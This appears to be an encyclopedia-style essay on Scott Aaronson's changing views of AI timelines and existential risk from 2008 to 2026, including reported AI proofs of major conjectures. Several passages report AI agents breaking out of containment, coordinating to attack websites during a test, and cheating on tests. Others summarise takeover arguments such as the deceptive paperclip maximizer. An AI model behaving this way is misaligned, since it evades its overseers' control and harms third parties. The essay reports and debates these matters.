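Aaronson published *On being wrong about AI* on December 13, 2023, after people who expect AI to destroy humanity circulated a clip of the 2009 debate on Twitter. He took this as ridicule, though Liron Shapira, who had posted some of the quotations, wrote in the comments that he hadn't meant to attack him. Aaronson said he had been wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might start to change civilization within a decade or so, and that he went over the mistake every day. He then offered six points in defense of his past self.

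Yudkowsky had not foreseen how AI would advance either. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary key, but the advance came from scaling neural networks. This criticism is fair, though one reader in 2012 had insisted that Yudkowsky used "key" only as shorthand for all the insights that AI would need. Aaronson's own 2008 picture of a million little keys does not describe scaling well either. The 2009 dispute, however, was about timing, and Yudkowsky came much closer on that. Shapira recalled Yudkowsky's estimate as "probably smaller number of decades."

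Aaronson also pointed out that hardly anyone had predicted the rise of neural networks from about 2012, and that most AI experts had missed it too. He named Kurzweil as the exception, but thought that no sound method could produce forecasts as precise as a Singularity in 2045. In the comments he compared Kurzweil to people who got rich by buying Bitcoin in 2010, many of whom seemed to believe in every new thing.

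Peter Norvig, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, was less dismissive. He found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and based on little more than "some things follow an exponential curve, so this will too." But he said that many had come true and that Kurzweil's record was better than his own. Norvig had said much the same a decade earlier and still had not resolved the conflict, though over time he leaned more toward Kurzweil. When another reader suggested that Aaronson could have relied on Kurzweil's curves, Aaronson answered that extending them is at most a heuristic, which worked here and failed elsewhere. That is a good reason not to trust Kurzweil's dates, but a weaker reason to prefer one's own, which is the comparison Norvig was making.

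Aaronson went further and said that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. Researchers still could not explain deep learning well enough to say which abilities would appear at which scale. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, agreed. He wrote that specialists in 2010 thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory implied such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. New methods, he added, "could have just as well taken 100 if not 1000 years." He concluded that the field had vastly overestimated both its theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

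Aaronson then became more generous to his past self, claiming that even in 1999 he would have found it plausible that a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on the whole internet, would show an impressive grasp of language. Belkin objected that nobody had grounds to believe this. Researchers commonly held that Markov models, which predict the next word from a limited stretch of preceding text, could not represent language adequately, and modern language models are technically Markov models. The old view makes sense if one imagines the model as a table with an entry for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a context of ten words, the table needs about 10⁴⁷ entries. Neural networks avoid the table by learning patterns that many contexts share. Belkin compared the sceptics to a chemist in 1880 who dismissed turning lead into gold, and was right to,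 given what was known then.

The comparison fits Belkin's colleagues better than it fits Aaronson. The chemist had a well-tested theory that ruled the thing out, whereas Aaronson had said in 2008 that nobody knew how hard AI was. Aaronson answered Belkin that he would only have thought the idea worth trying, and cited his thought of 2014 as evidence. He had added that thought to his list as a sixth point, but it hurts his case as much as it helps, because if an outsider could reach the idea from arguments already familiar in 2000, the boom was at least partly foreseeable.

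Another of the six points was that Aaronson changed his mind quickly once he saw the evidence, and did not invent reasons to dismiss it. This is true and to his credit, but it doesn't show that his earlier estimate was reasonable.

The remaining point was that nobody knew where AI was heading. Many of Aaronson's colleagues expected language models to stall when the internet text ran out, and never to reach the heights of human creativity. He said he didn't know whether they were right. He had not yet seen a language model produce an original mathematical insight, but he described in the comments how an AI might produce one. It would need a language model to draw on existing mathematics and form plans, and a way to keep strengthening itself through search, as the Go program AlphaGo had done. It would also need a proof checker such as Lean, because the chance that a long output contains no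 error falls exponentially with its length. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37 percent for 100 steps and less than 1 percent for 500. Aaronson had no idea how to combine these parts, but thought that whoever did might change the world.

Aaronson also blamed how people had put the question to him in 2009. He remembered having to either accept that a self-taught genius in a basement would probably soon summon a world-destroying "AI God," or reject the whole way of thinking. But his critics in 2008 had offered other choices, such as Nesov's case for planning without knowing the date.

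### Uncertainty in the exponent

Aaronson had thought that "for all I know, human-level AI might take thousands of years" already expressed radical uncertainty. He still believed in 2023 that no trend had reliably pointed to a date. But he concluded that he had been wrong to place the burden of proof only on those who predicted dramatic change, and not on those who predicted none. Most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. He wrote that one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse for assuming in practice that everything will stay basically the same.

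An example shows how much his phrase leaves open. To be uncertain in the exponent is to expect a wait of 10ˣ years without knowing x. Assume, purely for illustration, that in 2009 the wait for human-level AI was between 10 and 10,000 years, with the probability spread evenly over x. Waits of 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years and 1,000 to 10,000 years then each get one-third of the probability. The chance that AI arrives within t years is

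(log₁₀ t − 1) / 3

for any t in the range. For 17 years, which runs to 2026, this gives (1.23 − 1) / 3, or about 8 percent. For a century it gives 33 percent. The median wait is 316 years, and the average is about 1,450 years because the longest waits dominate it. Someone with these beliefs could honestly offer "centuries or millennia" as a best guess and still see a 16 percent chance of AI within 30 years.

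The chance of arrival within 17 years rises to 31 percent if the range starts at one year instead of ten, and falls to zero if it starts at 100 years.

Aaronson's best guess of 2008 fits the range that starts at ten years, but his reasoning from that guess does not. In the comments that year he asked how anyone could know what to do about a Singularity "many centuries off," and his answer to Muehlhauser in 2013 implied that he gave no significant weight to the next few decades. A 16 percent chance of something that might transform or end civilization is significant. Either his real range started much later than ten years, or he ignored its early end. He leaned toward the second explanation when a reader asked whether his uncertainty was still in the exponent. He said he still had plenty of it, and his failure was "mainly one of omission." He should have acknowledged a strong possibility of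 AI within a decade or two and thought through what would follow.

One commenter, Alex K, disputed the lesson. He argued that not everything will stay the same, but any particular thing is much more likely to stay roughly as it is than to change radically, so he had been right to expect AI to take decades even though he turned out to be wrong. This is a sensible rule for picking the most likely outcome, but it doesn't justify ignoring the others, as Aaronson did. People insure their houses against risks much smaller than 8 percent, so a chance of that size is worth taking into account.

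Aaronson applied this lesson in replying to the physicist Mark Srednicki, who saw no sign that human-level AI was close. He told Srednicki that in 2009 he had found it plausible that hundreds or thousands of years would pass before any AI could do what GPT-4 was now doing. If Srednicki had thought so too, Aaronson argued, he should sharply revise his other AI timelines, because that one had proved far too long.

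In April, Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he was "not a very good prognosticator" and couldn't foresee the next few years even in quantum computing theory. In December he thought it might be wisest to refuse all predictions. This is hard to reconcile with his own lesson, because people who decline to estimate a risk usually go on acting as if it were zero.

### Fast progress without doom

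Aaronson accepted in 2023 that AI was advancing fast, but he didn't accept the standard argument that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky summarized that argument on a panel with Aaronson that year. He said that people will build something smarter than humanity that they don't understand and whose preferences they couldn't shape, and that if it doesn't care about them one way or the other, they will probably end up dead.

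The argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips and takes the iron from people's blood to make more. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* Aaronson granted that such a machine could exist, but rejected the thesis as a guide to what is likely. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and he said he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis," on which intelligence and good goals are loosely connected. He argued that the paperclip machine would have to master human moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own purpose. He thought education had improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and cited the abolition of slavery. He also called the Second World War a test of the thesis, in which the more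 moral side won partly because it attracted the smarter scientists.

A commenter called AG replied that German universities had been among the best in the world before the Nazis came to power. Aaronson answered that support for Nazism there had come mainly from ideologues and philosophers, and that most mathematicians and physicists had opposed it. AG then named two prominent mathematicians, Helmut Hasse and Oswald Teichmüller, as counterexamples.

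But Aaronson had given a better reply in 2012. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had objected that a truly intelligent machine would stop and ask why it cared so much about paperclips. Aaronson told him to imagine that the machine got the equivalent of an orgasm from each paperclip. He noted that most intelligent people don't give up sex just because mathematics is more interesting, and that the machine might care about humans no more than humans care about bacteria. This reply also answers his 2023 argument. Education may improve people because they already have some empathy to build on, but a machine could learn everything about human morality without acquiring any empathy.

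Aaronson made a stronger argument when he asked what ChatGPT's goal was. One could say that it was to be helpful and inoffensive, or to predict the next word, or both, or neither. Future AIs might also have partial or changeable goals, which is a reason to doubt that they will pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. This argument doesn't assume that intelligence makes anyone good, but it also doesn't show that the AIs' goals will be safe.

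He also gave what he called an emotional answer. Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and he did not want to fear an alien mind "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart." This explains his attitude but does not address Yudkowsky's worry that such a mind might be indifferent to people.

Aaronson had written that he might accept a 2 percent risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and some readers took this for a forecast. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him to justify the figure, he adopted it as his estimate of the probability of doom. He saw about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favored going ahead with AI research, with "extreme caution."

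In December he joked that he had derived the figure by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology." He took the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his rationalist friends might consider sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends might:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

A reader pointed out that Aaronson should have averaged the chances of survival in the same way and rescaled the two results to add up to one, which gives 3 percent. Aaronson replied that he hadn't been serious. The ordinary average of the original two numbers is 25 percent, so the choice of method changes the result far more than the reader's correction does.

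By December he had also narrowed the 2 percent to the "classic" paperclip kind of disaster. He gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI was one cause among several, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything people do. He had written in March that the survivors of such a catastrophe could still argue about how much AI was to blame.

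## AI results of 2025 and 2026 and Aaronson's statement that the singularity has begun

In December 2023 Aaronson had not yet seen a language model produce an original mathematical insight. In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking supplied a key step of a proof in a paper he wrote with Freek Witteveen of the Dutch research institute CWI. Aaronson said in *The QMA Singularity* that none of his earlier papers had relied on AI in this way.

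QMA (Quantum Merlin Arthur) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover, Merlin, can convince a checker, Arthur, that the answer is yes by sending him a quantum state to test on a quantum computer. If the answer is yes, some state makes Arthur accept with probability at least 2/3, and if it is no, every state makes him accept with probability at most 1/3. The Quantum Insider's *GPT-5 Serves as Research Assistant* explains that Arthur can repeat the test and combine the results to push these probabilities toward 1 and 0.

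Nobody knew whether the 2/3 could always become exactly 1. In June 2025 Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery got it to within a doubly exponentially small distance of 1, such as 1/2^(2¹⁰), or about 10⁻³⁰⁸, for a problem of size 10. Their method was "black-box," meaning it ran Arthur's test without using any details of how the test works. Aaronson asked whether such methods could get any closer, and about a week later he and Witteveen had proved that they can't.

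The hard step concerned a large matrix, E(θ), that changes as a number θ goes from 0 to 1. Its largest eigenvalue corresponds to the highest probability that Arthur accepts. Aaronson and Witteveen had to show that this eigenvalue could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for a long stretch. The matrix's entries are well-behaved functions of limited degree, which can't change too abruptly, but the largest eigenvalue is not such a function.

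GPT-5 took five minutes to give a confident answer that Aaronson could see was wrong. He explained why, and it tried again. After a few rounds, within half an hour, it proposed looking at

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues λᵢ. An eigenvalue of 0.5 adds 2 to the sum, and an eigenvalue of 0.999999 adds a million, so the total becomes enormous when the largest eigenvalue gets very close to 1. The sum is also a ratio of two polynomials of controlled degree, and known theorems limit how such a ratio can behave. Aaronson and Witteveen checked the step without AI.

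Several readers pointed out that the function was a standard tool in the study of random matrices. Aaronson agreed that it should have been obvious, and thought he and Witteveen would have solved the problem in a week or two. Phillip Harris, a commenter, then suggested using the determinant det(I − E) instead. This is the product of 1 − λᵢ over the eigenvalues λᵢ of E, so it shrinks toward zero when any eigenvalue approaches 1. Aaronson thought Harris's version simplified the argument and solved one of the paper's open problems.

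Aaronson judged that AI almost certainly could not yet write a whole research paper that was correct and good, but that it could help people get unstuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing. The reasoning models of a year earlier had been much worse at this.

That description was out of date within a year. In August 2026, Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Two commenters objected that the result he liked best, a lower bound for a function called the permanent, came from applying known techniques. Aaronson doubted that this was "literally our last year alive," but thought it was clearly the last year of research in the style he had known.

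### "The Age of Wonders and Terrors"

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), an essay of September 15, begins with what Aaronson and other sceptics used to say. Twenty years earlier, they thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving AI would take over the world from a hacker's basement without warning. They expected that people would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and see AIs solve major math problems, even the Clay Millennium Problems, which carry prizes of $1 million each. They said the time to panic would be when these signs appeared.

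Aaronson argued that these things had now happened, so a sceptic who had meant what he said in 2006 ought to be panicking. He described his own position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for late 2026, and wrote it as a scream, a long string of capital A's. Although he still unloaded the dishwasher, he wrote that the singularity "*has already started*; it's just wildly unevenly distributed."

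The mathematical sign was a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth. An OpenAI model showed that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its 166-page solution used at least $15 million of computing and built on an approach by two human mathematicians. OpenAI and others disputed who deserved credit for which parts. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that two people in that dispute, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, announced a stronger solution in November.

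The other sign fits less well. Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese response to the essay, describes 1,200 agents that found a shared message board during a test and then attacked websites, which matches the breakout and the conspiring. But Aaronson had noted in August that AIs were breaking out to cheat on the tests people had given them, not to pursue strange goals of their own.

Aaronson also drew up this list from memory after the events, which makes a good match easier to find. However, he had written down one sign in 2008, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI had not proved it when he published the essay, but did so two months later. That proof is better evidence for his argument than anything in the essay.

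Aaronson asked whether, if someone had sent him the news of the past few weeks twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. He answered "yes, absolutely," and ruled out changing the criterion now. This test is a good defense against people who dismiss each achievement once it arrives, but it is weaker as evidence of what comes next, because his younger self could have misread the signs. For example, the Moon landings, which he had cited in 2008, did not lead to the colonization people expected.

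In 2008 Aaronson had called the Singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds." He still granted that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, but he compared himself to a Jew whose evangelical neighbors ask him to accept Christ only once the Second Coming has happened. He argued that people no longer had to believe in extrapolations, "only in the front-page news."

Aaronson's essay is bleak about his own profession. He expected that any theorems he proved from then on would be for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to prove them. He no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about careers. His 13-year-old daughter joked that if she wanted to become a mathematician, she had maybe two more weeks. In August he had wondered whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if it meant the end of mathematics as something people pass on to curious children.

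### Has a singularity begun?

The economist Alex Tabarrok reposted much of the essay without comment in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Huxiu worried less about malicious machines than about science producing answers that people don't understand. Science could then appear to thrive while people lost the ability to judge what was worth studying.

Before the essay appeared, the blogger McDonald had made a more direct objection in *The scary, scary singularity*, calling the singularity "still theoretical" because AI did not seem to have made the world economy grow any faster. Steady growth is evidence against the claim that Kurzweil's version has begun, but the economy could look normal until late in an intelligence explosion of Yudkowsky's kind. Aaronson conceded most of McDonald's point with the phrase "unevenly distributed". He did so again in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), where he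 wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for the 372 mathematical results OpenAI had released on October 6.

The disagreement is then about whether progress in mathematics will spread to other fields. Yudkowsky thinks it will. He argued in a comment, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test," including the work of improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but the production line might be able to make it so.

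Mathematics has a great advantage in testing, because a computer can check an attempted proof cheaply and with near certainty, whereas a trial of a drug against aging might take decades. AI research lies in between, since a training run gives a measurable result but takes money and time. McDonald's observation is therefore equally compatible with the early stages of an intelligence explosion and with a revolution that stays mostly in fields with quick, reliable tests.

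Other critics doubt that the proofs show much intelligence. Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, described them as brute force, with thousands of chatbots trying combinations of existing mathematics until one passes every check. Blind search can't explain the results, because a 100-step proof with only ten choices at each step would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many for any computer to try. The models must have some way of selecting promising steps, whether or not that counts as intelligence.

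### Aaronson's view of the risk

In 2023 Aaronson estimated the risk of AI doom at about 2 percent. In the 2026 essay he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and that he had been wrong. He still saw "enormous uncertainty," however, and did not accept that doom was likely. He thought the outcome would depend on how well people directed AI toward human flourishing.

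His emphasis did change. In October he urged mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to pace their progress, solve alignment and prevent a catastrophe for civilization. He had also just announced a new course on AI alignment theory at the University of Texas.

On November 20, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that many of the smartest people he knew expected self-improving AI and the end of the known world within 12 to 18 months. He had offered this to his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, as a reason not to worry about a leak in their house. She replied that they should still fix the leak. (In 2008 he had made much the same case himself, writing that superintelligence did not remove the need to deal with "mundane matters" such as war and disease.)

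Five days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week felt very much as he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity. He hoped it would be a singularity "merely" for hard math problems. These statements include no probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with his 2 percent, but he sounds much more alarmed in them than in what he wrote in 2023.

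He soon had less reason to hope that the changes would stay within mathematics. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public was in no immediate danger.

### The 2008 text in December 2026

| Aaronson in 2008 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI looks like a slog of "many more centuries or millennia," barring black swans | AI proves famous theorems; median forecasts for AI that beats top professionals in all desk work are 2047 and 2050 |
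| Proving the Riemann hypothesis "in 1 second or less" would be a mark of superhuman intelligence | AI has proved it, but not in a second |
| AI resembles P versus NP, whose easier prerequisites remain unsolved | AI has proved VP ≠ VNP, one such prerequisite; P versus NP is open |
| People could follow superhuman minds in "extreme slow motion" | Computers have checked the Riemann proof; mathematicians will probably need years to understand it |
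| The Singularity, an end to mortality and misery, is not near | Neither uploading nor an end to disease and death has arrived |

Aaronson mentioned the Riemann hypothesis in comment 12 under *The Singularity Is Far*, after a reader asked how anyone could discuss greater-than-human intelligence without defining it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to n has an error not much larger than √n. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to one trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, while √n is one million.

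On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved it. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

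William Newman, who expected human-level AI by about 2028, had objected in the same thread that the one-second condition set the bar much too high. He thought "singularity" could be a fair description if machines were only ten or a hundred times better and faster than people at designing and building more effective AIs. By that standard, proving the hypothesis at any speed is impressive, but machines' ability to do AI research matters more.

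The proof also tests Aaronson's claim about slow motion. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need about 99 years to finish it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In October, Moshkovitz found OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help, though she had worked on the problem for most of her career. She called the proof's central construction "alien craziness," but she could already describe roughly how it worked and expected to learn from it. So far people can follow these proofs slowly and with help, which is close to what Aaronson predicted, but this may not hold for minds far beyond today's models.

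The P versus NP problem, which Aaronson had used as a comparison, has an algebraic counterpart in the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had regarded this conjecture as a warmup since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns two functions of a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid with relatively few additions and multiplications. The conjecture was that no similarly short computation exists for the permanent.

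Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This bound outgrows every polynomial, because nᵏ equals exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log n. The result doesn't settle P versus NP, and it raised Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95 to 96 percent. He had earlier lowered it from 97 percent after AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

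A day later OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2, and he had doubted them only because they had no strong argument. His habit of distrusting confident guesses had misled him about AI, but it helped him here. He had not expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. In 2008 he wrote that climbers can't see how far away the summit is, and by that standard this feeling is weak evidence. The speed at which related problems were being solved is better evidence, and he had nothing like it in 2008.

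AI also settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had proposed in 2009 that if a low-degree polynomial takes yes-or-no inputs, gives values between 0 and 1, and varies a reasonable amount, then at least one input must noticeably influence the result. They had shown that if this were true, a quantum computer could not answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The famous quantum speedups, such as Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, exploit a hidden pattern in the input, which most random inputs lack.

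The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced its result on November 6 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). PSI found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) joked that people should listen to him more, since his prediction had been right. Only 14 months earlier, GPT-5 had needed several corrections from him to find one function.

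Uploading, the example Aaronson gave in 2008 of what he meant by a singularity, has so far advanced much more slowly than human-designed AI. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working emulation. Hanson forecast brain emulation by about 2058, which is still three decades away, and AI might speed up the work.

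In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, when he would be 97. Aaronson had noted in 2008 that Kurzweil took hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living to see it.

Other forecasters expect a longer wait for AI that can do most kinds of work. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) said 2047. Without that assumption, the medians would be the same or later. But the institute polled them in April and May, before the autumn's results, and Yudkowsky noted that a week before the Riemann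 hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. That error is a reason to doubt forecasts about problems whose solutions a computer can check, but it gives less reason to doubt forecasts about law, teaching or management, where nobody has an equivalent of Lean.
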